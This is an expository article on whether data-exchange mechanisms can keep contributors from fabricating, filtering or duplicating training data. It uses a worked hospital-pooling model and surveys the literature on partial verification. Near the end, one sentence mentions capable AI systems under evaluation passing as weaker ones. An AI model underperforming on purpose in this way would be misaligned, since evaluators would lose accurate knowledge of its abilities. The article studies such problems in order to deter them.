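# Can truthful data sharing be sustained? Fabricated, filtered and partly verifiable training data in data-exchange mechanisms

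## What a data exchange is and how contributors can cheat

In a data exchange, participants each collect data, submit them under published rules and receive in return the other participants' data, a model trained on everyone's data, or money. Participants may be hospitals, drug companies, research groups, or individuals selling through a marketplace. They have a reason to share because collecting and cleaning a record takes time, equipment and expertise, while copying a finished record costs almost nothing. Ten laboratories that need the same thousand measurements can pay for them once and share them instead of each paying separately.

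The best-known problem with data sharing is free-riding. A member that will receive everyone else's data anyway has little reason to pay for its own. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) study this problem in fields such as healthcare and academic research, where law or custom often rules out payment. They propose a contract under which each pair of members swaps records one for one. They assume the records are genuine, but concede in their closing discussion that members may "fabricate, filter, or manipulate data" in ways that are hard to detect. They leave open whether truthful reporting can be sustained when members can cheat in these ways.

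### Exchanges in operation

Cosmos pools patient records from health systems that use the software of Epic, an American maker of electronic health records. Epic's *Cosmos* page lists 2,358 hospitals and 310 million patients. Under Epic's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025), access goes mainly to organisations that contribute, and nobody may sell the data. Each member must send a defined set of data from all patient encounters, with a few exclusions, which in effect forbids leaving records out. The data flow automatically from the system in which the hospital documents its care, so a hospital that wanted to invent patients would probably have to invent them there. An exchange whose members prepare their own files lacks this safeguard. But the agreement offers the pooled data "AS IS", without any warranty, and a hospital misled by another's bad records could recover very little in damages.

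Drug companies have a harder time sharing data because their data are trade secrets. In the AI Structural Biology Network, a group of nine drug companies, each member trains a copy of a model on its own computers and sends back only the updated parameters, a method called federated learning. Five members used it to improve OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and of the molecules bound to them, with more than 20,000 private structures. Apheris, which operates the network, reports on its *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* page that the resulting model beat every model tuned on a single company's data, which gives companies a reason to join. But because the data stay secret, no member can check another's records for signs of fabrication.

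Eli Lilly's TuneLab makes a similar trade with smaller firms. Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform* reports that selected biotech companies use models that Lilly trained on its own research data, and contribute training data in return. *Forces of Law 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, counts the warranties on training data, and the question of who pays if they are wrong, among the most consequential terms in any model licence.

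### A model of the contributor

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, give a model simple enough to solve by hand. A contributor first decides how many records $n$ to collect, at a cost $c$ each. These records are its true dataset, $X$. It then submits a dataset $Y = f(X)$, where $f$ can be any procedure that turns one dataset into another, of the same size or a different one. An honest contributor submits $X$ unchanged. The operator collects the submissions and gives each contributor an allocation, such as the others' data. Finally, the contributor computes its own estimate from its true dataset, its submitted dataset and the allocation.

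Much of the trouble comes from that final step, which is easy to overlook. A contributor that has invented records can discard them before doing its own analysis, but the other members can't because they don't know which records are invented.

A contributor's loss is the squared error of its estimate plus what it spent on collecting data. Chen and colleagues measure the error in the worst case over all possible values of the unknown quantity. Otherwise, the best strategy in theory would be to collect nothing and guess, since a correct guess has no error and costs nothing.

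A handful of terms from game theory describe what a good exchange would achieve:

- The **mechanism** is the published rule that turns all the submissions into what each contributor gets.
- A mechanism has a **truthful equilibrium** if honest submission is each contributor's best choice provided that the others are honest. This is a Nash equilibrium: nobody gains by deviating alone.
- **Dominant-strategy truthfulness** is stronger. Honesty must be best whatever the others do, even if they are all lying.
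- **Individual rationality** means that no contributor does worse by taking part than by working alone.
- A mechanism is **efficient** if the contributors' losses add up to the smallest total that any arrangement could reach.

Chen and colleagues aim for the weaker kind of truthfulness. So do Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, which uses the same $Y = f(X)$ set-up for data of any type. Both groups judge a submission by comparing it with the other members' data. The comparison is only as good as those data, so the condition "provided that the others are honest" matters a good deal.

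### Twenty-five hospitals

Suppose $m = 25$ hospitals all want to know the average effect of a treatment. Individual results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a known standard deviation $\sigma = 10$ and an unknown mean. Each record costs $c = 0.01$, in the same units as squared error. The average of $n$ independent records has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$.

A hospital on its own therefore minimises

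$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + cn.$$

One more record lowers the error by about $\sigma^2/n^2$ and costs $c$, so the hospital stops collecting when these are equal, at $n = \sigma/\sqrt{c} = 100$ records. Its error and collection cost are then 1 each, for a total loss of 2 (in general, $2\sigma\sqrt{c}$). The 25 hospitals' losses add up to 50.

If the hospitals pool their data, each can use every record. With $N$ records in the pool, the total loss is $m\sigma^2/N + cN$, which is smallest at $N = 500$. Each hospital then collects $\sigma/\sqrt{cm} = 20$ records instead of 100. Its error falls to $100/500 = 0.2$ and its cost is also 0.2, so its loss is 0.4. The total loss is $2\sigma\sqrt{mc} = 10$, which is a fifth of the total without pooling and the lowest that any arrangement can achieve.

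If one hospital collects nothing while the other 24 carry on, it receives 480 records, pays for none, and has a loss of $100/480$, or about 0.208. Free-riding nearly halves its loss, while the loss for each of the others rises only from 0.400 to 0.408. In general, the free-rider's loss is $\sigma\sqrt{mc}/(m-1)$, which is lower than the loss from contributing whenever there are at least three members.

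Each hospital weighs the cost of a record against the benefit to itself and ignores the benefit to the other 24, so it adds to the pool only while the pool holds fewer than 100 records. Under plain pooling, the pool therefore stops growing at 100 records, the amount a single hospital would have collected for its own use. The total loss is $\sigma\sqrt{c}(m+1) = 26$. If the hospitals split the work evenly, each collects four records and has a loss of 1.04. That is still better than working alone, so the arrangement is individually rational, but it wastes most of what sharing could have gained.

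### The obvious repair, and what defeats it

The natural response is a minimum contribution: the operator shares the pool only with hospitals that submit at least 20 records.

The rule works if hospitals can drop records but can't invent or alter them. A hospital that submits 20 records loses 0.4, while one that submits fewer gets nothing back and loses at least 2. A twenty-first record would cost 0.01 and reduce the error by only about 0.0004, so no hospital has a reason to add one. Chen and colleagues prove that under this restriction the rule has a truthful equilibrium and is individually rational and efficient. They suggest that it suits settings where regulation prevents fabrication, such as hospitals.

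Without the restriction, the rule no longer prevents free-riding. A hospital can make up 20 numbers, submit them, receive the other 480 records, delete the made-up numbers and compute its average. Its loss is 0.208, the same as if it had free-ridden on a pool with no minimum contribution.

The minimum contribution leaves the other hospitals worse off than they were under plain pooling. Under plain pooling, a hospital received the same data whatever it submitted, so it had no reason to lie. A shirker simply sent nothing, and the pool was 20 records short. With a minimum contribution, the shirker has a reason to send invented records. Suppose these average 10 too high, an error of one standard deviation. The honest hospitals can't tell them from real ones, so they average all 500 records, and each ends up with a loss of about 0.55, compared with 0.41 under plain pooling. If the invented average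 is off by more than about 32, the honest hospitals would have done better to stay out of the exchange and collect 100 records each.

Clinton and colleagues describe the general dilemma. A mechanism that rewards everyone equally gives contributors no reason to lie but also no reason to collect data, while one that rewards quantity encourages them to collect data or pretend they have. Chen and colleagues address this by returning degraded data to contributors whose submissions disagree with the rest.

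### Five kinds of manipulation

The crudest choice of $f$ is to invent numbers from nothing. The table compares five manipulations by one hospital under the 20-record rule with the behavior of an honest hospital and a simple shirker. The other 24 hospitals each collect 20 records, submit them unchanged and average everything they hold. All figures follow from the model above.

| What the hospital does | Its own loss | Loss of each honest hospital |
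|---|---|---|
| Honest: collects 20 records, submits them | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shirking: collects and submits nothing, and is shut out unless there is no minimum | 0.21 with no minimum | 0.41 |
| Filtering: collects 25 records, hides the five lowest | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Altering: collects 20 records, adds 10 to each | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Duplication: collects two records, submits each ten times | 0.23 | 0.47 |
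| Invention: submits 20 made-up records that average 10 too high | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitted model: collects two records, submits 20 drawn from a bell curve centred on their average | 0.23 | 0.48 |

Filtering, or submitting only some of one's genuine records, does not save money. The hospital in the table paid for five records and then hid them, and its loss went up. A contributor that filters must have a motive outside the formula. It may want its results to look better than they were, or to keep its most informative cases from a competitor. An auditor who checked all 20 submitted records against the patients' files would find nothing wrong with any of them, because the harm to the other contributors comes from which records were selected.

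Altering values has a similar motive but does more harm. The hospital keeps its true figures for its own use, so the change doesn't hurt it and, within the model, doesn't help it either. All of the harm falls on the honest hospitals. Clinton and colleagues mention earlier work by Dorner and colleagues on a narrow version of this case, in which contributors can misreport only by adding a number to their true values.

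Duplication saves the hospital money, but padding a submission this way does more harm than plain shirking. If there were no minimum and the hospital had submitted its two genuine records once each, the others would have had 482 good records and a loss of about 0.41. Sending each record ten times gives two patients the weight of 20, so anything unusual about those two skews everyone's average.

When contributors are paid in money, they can profit directly from invented or duplicated data, even if they have no use for the data they help to build. Kled, a startup that pays people for uploads and sells the material to companies and AI laboratories, withdrew from Nigeria in May 2026. Pluboard's *Data startup Kled exits Nigeria citing widespread fraud and fake IDs* (2026) quotes the company's statement, which put the fraud rate there at about 95% and listed black screens, duplicate photos, pictures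 taken from the internet and AI-generated images. Nobody outside Kled seems to have checked that figure. Such fraud can hurt honest contributors as well as buyers. Kled blocked the whole country, so honest Nigerians also lost their income from it.

Black screens are easy to spot. Records drawn from a fitted model are much harder to detect, and Chen and colleagues single them out as the way to get around any naive test of quality. The hospital in the last row of the table collects two real records, takes their average, and generates 20 values around it using the true standard deviation, which everyone knows. The submission has no repeated values and has the proper bell shape. Its centre has a root-mean-square error of about seven, because two records give a poor estimate of the mean, but an operator who doesn't know the true mean can't see this error directly. The hospital spends 0.02 on collection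 and ends up with a loss of 0.23, still far below the honest 0.40. For the others, the result is slightly worse than duplication, because the submission still gives two patients the weight of 20 and adds random noise that hides this.

The same trick is possible with images and text as well as simple numbers. To imitate dishonest contributors in their experiments, Clinton and colleagues padded image datasets with pictures generated by diffusion models, and text datasets with the output of large language models.

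## Why lying about data is a different problem from lying about costs

A contributor can submit truthful data and still lie about what records cost it or what they are worth to it. The operator needs both figures to decide how much each member should collect, but only the members know them. A hospital may overstate its costs in the hope of a smaller quota. Economists have studied this kind of lie for decades and have good remedies for it. Hakim and colleagues prove that their contract withstands such lies, but one step of the proof fails once members can invent records.

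### The fair-exchange contract

Under the contract, each pair of members swaps as many records as the smaller of the two has collected. If member $i$ collects $x_i$ records, it ends up with

$$t_i = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \min\{x_i, x_j\}$$

records in total, and its payoff is $b_i(t_i) - c_i x_i$, where $b_i$ is its benefit from data and $c_i$ its cost per record. Each extra record adds less benefit than the one before.

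A hospital that collects one more record gets one more from every partner that holds at least as many. If $K$ hospitals, itself included, are at or above that level, it pays for one record and gains $K$. It therefore carries on until the value of a further record has fallen to $c_i/K$. Hakim and colleagues call the total at which it stops the $K$-data level:

$$s_i^K = \max\{s : b_i'(s) \ge c_i/K\}.$$

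Members report these levels, one for each possible $K$. This is effectively a cost report, because the levels follow from a member's costs and benefits.

In the example of the 25 hospitals, the benefit is the negative squared error, $-100/t$, made linear near zero so that it stays finite. With $c = 0.01$, the levels are $100\sqrt{K}$. A hospital on its own wants 100 records, and one whose 24 partners all match it wants 500.

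The operator sets the quotas from the lowest up. It starts with $K = 25$, finds the member with the smallest reported level and fixes that member's total at that level. It then repeats this with $K = 24$ for the remaining members, never going below the total it has just fixed, and continues until every member has a total. The totals determine how much each member must collect. If the hospitals are identical, each has a total of 500 and a quota of 20, which is also the efficient amount. The last of those 20 records brings in 25 records worth 0.0004 each, which just covers its cost of 0.01, and the other members would not match a twenty-first.

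The contract alone doesn't guarantee this result. If every hospital collects four records, a hospital that collects a fifth gets no extra records from the others, so it has no reason to collect it. Any common level from four to 20 records is an equilibrium, and the lowest is as inefficient as plain pooling. The algorithm picks the highest. Hakim and colleagues prove that no other pattern of collection, whether or not it is an equilibrium, would make one member better off without making another worse off.

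### Why a false cost report does not pay

Suppose one hospital claims that its records cost 0.04 each. The hospital's level for $K = 25$ is then 250, so the operator settles it first and gives it a quota of ten. If the claim is false, the hospital saves 0.10 on collection, but it holds 250 records instead of 500. Its squared error doubles to 0.4, so its loss rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

A hospital whose records cost 0.04 each has no reason to hide it. Its loss is 0.8 if it reports the high cost and 1.0 if it poses as an ordinary hospital and has to collect 20 records. Exaggerating the demand for data doesn't help a hospital either. If a hospital claims to want 600 records, even if its partners don't match the extra ones it must collect, it gets a quota of 120. Its partners still collect 20 each, and its loss is about 1.37.

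The general proof has the same two halves. A member that makes itself look keener moves later in the order, and everyone settled before it keeps the same quota. At best, the members above it match each extra record it contributes, but at its honest quota even that exchange was no longer worthwhile. A member that makes itself look less keen loses a record from every partner above it for each record it avoids contributing, and at its honest quota those records were still worth having.

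Hakim and colleagues state the result as a Nash equilibrium. But if the operator can fully enforce the quotas, their argument holds whatever the other members report, so reporting costs honestly is in effect a dominant strategy.

The analysis covers three degrees of enforcement. With full enforcement, every member must submit exactly its quota. With partial enforcement, a member that submits less than its quota gets nothing, and one that submits more gets no credit for the excess. Members may also collect extra data for their own use. Honest reporting remains an equilibrium because this option doesn't change the general shape of the benefit curve.

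When the quota is not enforced, a member can gain by lying. Hakim and colleagues give an example with two members, for whom each record costs 1 to collect. The first gains 100 if it ends up with at least ten records, and the second gains 20 if it ends up with at least eight. If both are honest, the operator recommends that they collect six and four, and the first member's payoff is $100 - 6 = 94$. If the first member claims that data are worthless to it, the operator recommends zero and eight. The second member collects eight. The first then collects five anyway, swaps them for five of the second member's records to reach ten, and earns 95. The second member's payoff drops from 16 to 12.

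The same thing can happen with smooth benefits that meet the paper's assumption of steadily diminishing returns, which these all-or-nothing benefits do not. Suppose two hospitals have the usual benefit of $-100/t$, and one pays 0.01 per record while the other pays 0.005. Honest reports give each a quota of about 71. If the lower-cost hospital claims to have no use for data, its partner gets a quota of 100. The lower-cost hospital then collects 100 as well and swaps them all, which cuts its loss from 1.06 to 1.00 and raises its partner's from 1.41 to 1.50. Under partial enforcement, the same claim would give it a cap of zero and leave it to work alone, with a loss of 1.41. The operator can enforce the quotas that follow from members' reports without finding out what a record really costs.

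### Twenty invented records

One of the 25 hospitals can report its costs honestly, accept its quota of 20, and submit 20 invented records. The operator counts them and finds the quota met, so even full enforcement doesn't catch the hospital. Its loss falls from 0.4 to 0.208, as it did under the minimum-contribution rule.

If the invented results vary as much as real ones but their mean is one standard deviation too high, a partner that averages its 500 records has a squared error of 0.36 instead of 0.2. A hospital that suspects this has reason to give less weight to all the data it receives. If it ignores that data entirely, it is back to working alone, with a loss of 2.

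The proof fails because it uses a single number, $x_i$, for what a member pays for, what it uses and what it hands over. Once a member can invent records, these come apart. Write $n_i$ for the number it collects and $y_i$ for the number it submits. Its payoff becomes

$$b_i\Big(n_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \min\{y_i, y_j\}\Big) - c_i n_i.$$

Both halves of the proof rely on a member's costs changing by exactly $c_i(x_i' - x_i)$ when it submits $x_i'$ records instead of $x_i$. This is why a member eventually stops adding records, and why a bigger quota is a burden as well as a benefit. In the new formula, raising $y_i$ brings in more data without adding to the member's costs. The member therefore does best to submit a full quota and collect only the data it would still want after receiving its partners' data, which here is none.

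The proof also assumes that a member is never worse off when others contribute more. This assumption matters for the claim that no other outcome is better for everyone, but it is false once some contributions are fake.

### What makes false data harder to deter

A true cost report is no more expensive to make than a false one, but true data cost 0.01 a record, while crude fakes cost almost nothing. To get honest cost reports, an operator only has to make sure that lying brings no advantage, but to get honest data, the operator must also make up for the money that a liar saves. Good fakes cost a little more than crude ones, but in the hospital example two real records were enough to imitate 20.

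The two lies also do different damage. When one hospital falsely claims a cost of 0.04, its partners end up with about 490 records instead of 500, and their losses rise from 0.400 to 0.404. All 490 are genuine, and each partner knows how many it has, so it can work out how far to trust its estimate. After the fabrication, a partner's loss is 0.56 but the partner believes it is 0.40, and in a medical study this false confidence may well be worse than the error.

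A participant that lies about its costs also can't escape the effects of the lie. If it gets its quota lowered to ten, it receives only ten records from each partner, and collecting more privately doesn't earn it any more from them. A participant that fabricates data, however, can undo its lie by deleting the 20 fake rows from a file.

Enforcement also helps less against lies about data, because it checks quantity. An operator can count records without knowing whether they are real observations. In federated learning, the operator never sees the data and may have to rely on members' own reports even for the count.

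The deepest difference is in how an operator could tell one type of contributor from another. Hospitals with different costs want different things. Given a choice between a small quota with little data in return and a large quota with a lot, a high-cost hospital prefers the first and a low-cost hospital the second. The operator can therefore learn their costs from their choices, even if nobody else knows those costs, as is usually the case. But a hospital's findings about its patients don't change what it wants. A hospital whose patients improved by five points and one whose patients improved by eight both want as much of everyone else's data as possible for as little work as possible, so no menu of quotas will separate them. The operator does have other contributors' data on the same question, and peer comparison judges each contributor by how well it agrees with that data.

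Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, prove that no payment rule can make collecting data a contributor's best choice when nobody else collects any. In their market, a broker buys records from contributors, who can fake them, and sells them to buyers who want to estimate an unknown mean. The broker knows everyone's costs, so lies about costs can't arise. If all the other contributors submit fabricated records, the broker has no real data to compare a submission with and can base payment only on the submission itself. An honest contributor can count only on the payment it would get under the least favourable value of the true mean. If it instead picks any mean and draws its records from a bell curve around that, it earns at least as much on average and saves the cost of collection.

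Therefore, no mechanism in this setting can make collecting data a dominant strategy for contributors. Mechanisms commonly make truthfulness about costs a dominant strategy, but under these assumptions, the most they can do for data is make honesty a contributor's best strategy when the others are honest.

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy compare the problem to moral hazard, the economists' term for shirking a task that an employer can't watch. Usually the employer sees the result of the work and knows what results to expect from someone who makes an effort. Here the contributor also reports the result, and nobody knows what it should look like, because a buyer who knew that would have no reason to buy the data.

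### Rules that pay for honest cost reports

Several mechanisms for data markets deal thoroughly with lying about costs but assume the data is truthful. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) proposes an early one, which gives each member a model whose accuracy depends on how much the member contributed. When the operator doesn't know the members' costs, it can choose how accuracy depends on contribution so that members reveal their costs. But it has to leave members some extra benefit, which economists call an information rent. Otherwise a low-cost member would do better by posing as a high-cost one.

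*From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that two popular ways of valuing data can reward sellers for lying even about costs. Leave-one-out valuation pays a seller the amount by which the buyers' models would get worse without its data. Data Shapley averages a seller's contribution over every possible group of other sellers. In a simulated market with one buyer and three sellers, a seller whose true cost factor was 5 did best by claiming 9 under the first rule and 8 under the second. When a seller claims a higher cost, the platform takes less data from it and can take more from its rivals to compensate. Under leave-one-out, the seller gains because its pay, like the buyers' results, falls by less than it saves by supplying less data.

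Two classic payment rules remove the temptation. Let $f(\hat c)$ be the amount of data the platform takes from a seller that reports a cost of $\hat c$, a quantity that never rises as the reported cost goes up. The Myerson rule pays

$$\hat c\, f(\hat c) + \int_{\hat c}^{\infty} f(u)\, du.$$

The first term covers the seller's reported costs and the second is its information rent. Suppose the platform buys $100 - 10\hat c$ records, and none if the reported cost is 10 or more. If a seller whose true cost is 5 reports it truthfully, it sells 50 records, receives 375 and spends 250, for a profit of 125. If it claims 7, it gets a better price per record but sells only 30, and its profit falls to 105. If it claims 3, it sells 70, and its profit is also 105.

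The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule pays each seller according to how much it affects everyone else's welfare. Fan and colleagues prove that the Myerson payment is the smallest that keeps sellers honest and willing to take part, and that the two rules coincide when nothing restricts how the platform divides its purchases.

A fabricator in the same market has a true cost per record of practically zero, and the Myerson rule makes it most profitable to report that cost truthfully. It reports zero, sells 100 invented records and makes a profit of 500, four times the honest seller's. Truthful cost reports help a platform buy from the sellers with the lowest costs, and if the platform can't recognise fakes, those sellers will be the fabricators.

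Fan and colleagues avoid this by assumption. In their main model, the platform already knows how much any mix of the sellers' data will improve each buyer's model, and sellers can lie only about their cost factor.

Even when nobody fabricates data, if buyers also have private information about what data are worth to them, Fan and colleagues prove that no mechanism can be truthful, efficient and acceptable to all participants without running a deficit. This matters in a data exchange, where every member is both buyer and seller. Hakim and colleagues avoid this result by settling for an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else, which is a weaker property than the smallest possible total loss.

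*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) extends truthful cost reporting to federated learning. The server uses a member's reported cost to calculate how much data the member would use if it trained alone, and charges a penalty if it uses less. A member could escape the penalty by overstating its cost, so a further stage makes members compete for rewards funded by one another's fees, which makes honest reporting a dominant strategy. In the hospital example, the target would be 100 records for each hospital and 2,500 in total, for a loss of 1.04 before fees and penalties. The loss is the same in the four-record equilibrium, but here it comes from collecting too much data.

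Bornstein and colleagues set aside corrupted model updates on the grounds that members are selfish, not malicious. But selfishness alone can lead a member to fabricate data, as with the hospital that invents 20 records to save money.

Reports about data quality fall somewhere between cost reports and the data themselves. *Incentivizing Data Collaboration* (Alaei, Daei Naby and Makhdoumi, 2025) studies members who know the quality of their own data and may lie about it. In the best mechanism, a member receives the jointly learned estimate only if its reported quality exceeds a threshold set for that member, and it pays a price that depends on how relevant the other members' data are to it. When members can also work to improve their data, each has a stronger incentive to do so if the others put in more effort.

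A lie about quality can make the shared result less accurate even if every record is genuine. In estimating a mean, the best weight for a record is inversely proportional to its variance, so a hospital that claims half its true standard deviation gets four times the weight it should. But if the records are genuine, anyone can detect this lie by measuring their spread. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) builds on this by having sellers report their costs and attach a free sample for judging the quality of their data. A seller able to invent records, however, could make the sample's spread as small as it liked.

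Both problems can also occur together. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) deals with surveys on sensitive matters, where respondents lose some privacy by answering and nobody can check their answers. Its method compares peers' answers and deliberately blurs the results to protect privacy. Because of the blurring, a respondent's best answer depends on how many people in the whole population take part and tell the truth, not just on one randomly chosen peer.

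### Rivals that tell each other their costs

Some of the oldest work on this subject is about Cournot markets, in which firms that sell similar goods each decide how much to produce. A firm plans better if it knows its rivals' costs, and much of the early literature concluded that firms would agree to share this information. That literature assumed that a firm could keep its costs secret but could not misstate them.

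Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, dropped that assumption and found that firms able to mislead each other always will. If rivals believed what they heard, every firm would announce the lowest possible cost, so that the others would expect it to produce a lot and would cut their own output. The announcements would all be the same, and nobody would learn anything from them. Cost figures come from internal accounts that no outsider audits, and a contract that punished false ones might break antitrust law. Ziv's remedy was to make announcing low costs expensive enough that only a firm that truly had them would do it. Firms could do this by burning money or, with much less waste, by paying one another.

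These firms lie in the opposite direction from the hospital that wanted a smaller quota, but their position is similar to that of the members in the two-member exchange without enforcement. A firm makes its announcement, watches others respond, and then produces whatever it likes.

Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, found a remedy that needs neither payments nor verification. In their example, two firms each have either low or high costs. They report privately to a trusted mediator, who makes an announcement only if both have reported high costs. A high-cost firm that claims low costs still gets its rival to produce less, but it no longer finds out what the rival will do.

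In one case of their model, each firm has low costs with probability 0.7 and can produce at most 0.9 units. With open announcements, a high-cost firm expects a profit of about 0.035 from honesty and 0.069 from lying. With the mediator, lying yields only 0.032, which is less than honesty yields. The scheme works because the two types value information differently. A low-cost firm produces at full capacity whatever it hears, so it loses nothing when the mediator stays silent. An operator dealing with false data can't rely on such a difference, because a fabricator wants the other members' records at least as much as an honest member does.

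The outcome is very different under the earlier assumption that firms can hide their costs but not misstate them. The firm with the lowest costs shows its accounts, because looking efficient makes its rivals cut back. Rivals then suspect any silent firm of having higher costs, so the next most efficient firm shows its accounts too. This continues until only the firm with the highest costs is silent, and its rivals can infer its costs from that. Neither assumption fits patient records well, because a hospital can leave out genuine records at will but can invent new ones only as far as the operator's checks allow.

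## Partial verification: rules for when only some lies are possible

Under partial verification, the operator always catches some kinds of false report but can miss others. Green and Laffont (1986) were the first to study this setting, in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. They asked when the revelation principle still holds, meaning that whatever the operator can achieve with any rule, it can also achieve with one under which contributors report honestly. If the principle holds, the operator needs to consider only honest rules.

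### Feasible reports

Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restates the model in full. An operator deals with one contributor, whose type $\theta$ only the contributor knows. In a data exchange, the type is the true dataset. The set $M(\theta)$ contains the contributor's feasible reports, meaning those that the operator won't catch, and it always includes the truth. The operator announces a rule $g$ that attaches an outcome to each report. The contributor then makes whichever feasible report brings the outcome it likes best. Call that report $\varphi(\theta)$. If the operator wants type $\theta$ to end up with the outcome $f(\theta)$, the rule works when

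$$g(\varphi(\theta)) = f(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

It works honestly if $\varphi(\theta) = \theta$ as well.

When contributors can report anything, an operator can turn any working rule into one that produces the same outcomes from honest reports and gives contributors no reason to lie. If type $\theta$ used to report $\varphi(\theta)$, the new rule responds to an honest report of $\theta$ with the outcome that $\varphi(\theta)$ used to bring. A contributor of type $\theta$ who claims to be $\theta'$ gets the outcome that went with $\varphi(\theta')$. The contributor could have had that outcome under the old rule by reporting $\varphi(\theta')$, but chose to report $\varphi(\theta)$, and so gains nothing by lying under the new one.

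That last step can fail under partial verification. Type $\theta$ may be able to pass as $\theta'$, and $\theta'$ may be able to report $\varphi(\theta')$, while $\theta$ can't report $\varphi(\theta')$ directly. Green and Laffont's nested range condition excludes this:

$$\theta' \in M(\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; M(\theta') \subseteq M(\theta).$$

The condition is that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. When this holds, the proof works unchanged.

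The principle also fails whenever the condition does. Suppose A can pass as B and B can pass as C, but A can't pass as C. Everyone wants to join, and the operator accepts only reports of C. B gets in by reporting C, while A stays out. To get the same result with truthful reports, the operator would have to accept reports of B, but then A could get in by reporting B.

Payments complicate this second half of the argument. If the operator can pay A more than membership is worth to it, and B can't pose as A to collect the money, then A will report honestly and stay out. The exact boundary is then harder to find. Auletta, Penna and colleagues had claimed that a version of the nested range condition was both necessary and sufficient when payments are possible. Lan Yu found the mistake, and they acknowledged it in *A response to “Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle”*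 (2011).

### Dropped records and two fakes

If contributors can drop records but can't add or change any, the feasible reports are the subsets of the true dataset. Any subset of a feasible report is then also feasible, so the nested range condition holds and the operator need only consider honest rules. A rule is honest here if no contributor would get a better outcome by submitting only part of its data, as is the case with the 20-record minimum.

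Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, study rules that elicit honest reports in a similar case, where a manager must choose one of several projects and an adviser that knows their profits has its own favourites. The adviser can hide evidence that a project is profitable but can't forge any. If it could lie freely, the manager would do no better than choosing at random. Because it can only understate profits, the manager can make more projects available when reported profits are higher, then let the adviser pick its favourite among them. With two projects, the most profitable rule on average always keeps one available and adds the other if its reported profit reaches a cutoff. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, uses a similar one-way restriction for AI systems under evaluation, where a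 capable system can pass as a weaker one but a weak system can't necessarily fake abilities it lacks. Tian proves a revelation principle for such interactions over time.

Invented records can violate this condition. Suppose the operator's check misses up to two fakes in a submission but always catches three or more. A hospital with 16 genuine records can then submit 18, and one with 18 can submit 20, but the hospital with 16 can't submit 20 because that would take four fakes. The condition fails in the same way for any limit on fakes above zero.

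Suppose the exchange wants to admit every hospital with at least 18 genuine records and no others. All hospitals want to get in, and faking records takes no money or effort.

| Genuine records | Largest submission that passes | Minimum of 18 | Minimum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 17 | Stays out | Stays out |
| 16 | 18 | Gets in with two fakes | Stays out |
| 17 | 19 | Gets in with one fake | Stays out |
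| 18 | 20 | Gets in honestly | Gets in with two fakes |
| 19 | 21 | Gets in honestly | Gets in with one fake |
| 20 | 22 | Gets in honestly | Gets in honestly |

If the exchange requires at least 18 records, it admits two kinds of hospital that it wanted to keep out. If it requires at least 20, it admits exactly the hospitals it wanted, but a hospital with 18 records must invent two to get in.

No honest rule can match this. If a rule accepts an honest submission of 18 records, a hospital with 16 can get in by adding two fakes. To remove that hospital's reason to lie, the operator must accept its honest submission of 16 too. But then a hospital with 14 can get in by adding two, and so on down to a hospital with no records. An honest rule must therefore admit every hospital or none, even if the check misses only one fake.

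In Green and Laffont's model, the minimum of 20 is a complete success, because only the outcome counts and the report has no other effect. In a data exchange, the reported records are also the data that participants receive. In the earlier example, each of the 25 hospitals should ideally collect 20 records. If the operator knows that its check misses two fakes, it can demand 22. Each hospital then collects 20, invents two, and receives 480 genuine records and 48 invented ones from the others. If the invented results average 10 too high, each hospital's loss is about 1.13, compared with 0.40 if everyone is honest and 1.04 under plain pooling with no minimum. If the hospitals instead draw their two fakes from a bell curve around their own averages, the loss is only about 0.42. Within the model, they have no reason to prefer either kind of fake, since each deletes its own.

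Strausz shows how to recover honest reports by separating a contributor's claim from the evidence it must present. Any contributor can make any claim, so a claim alone proves nothing. For each claim, the rule specifies an outcome and the evidence required to get it. In the example, a hospital that claims 18 genuine records would have to produce a file of 20 that passes the check. A hospital with 16 can't do this, while one with 18 can now tell the truth about how many records it has. Strausz proves that rules of this kind, with honest claims, can achieve whatever any other rule can. The operator doesn't need the power to compel contributors to show particular evidence if it has a punishment that every type dislikes, such as exclusion from the pool.

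Ordering each member to invent two records would be odd, but an exchange could make it practical. Once a hospital's file has passed the check, the operator could ask which two records are fake and delete them before sharing the file. The hospital neither loses nor gains by answering truthfully, so it would still lie if it had any reason to mislead the others.

### How hard it is to find the best rule

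In *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) study how to compute a good rule. The operator has a list of possible types, knows which types can pass as which others, and knows its loss from giving each outcome to each type. It wants the rule with the lowest expected loss. The researchers prove that this problem is NP-hard when the revelation principle doesn't hold, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the list grows. It is NP-hard even if the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection and every type wants acceptance. Allowing the operator to randomise doesn't remove the hardness.

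With two outcomes, a rule is a list of the reports that the operator accepts, and a type is accepted if it can make at least one report on the list. Each report added to the list may admit some types that the operator wants and others that it doesn't. With 30 possible reports, there are more than a billion possible lists. The two-fakes example is easy because the hospitals can be ranked by number of records, so the operator only has to choose a threshold. The search is harder when contributors differ in what they can fake, for instance if one can invent scans and another laboratory results.

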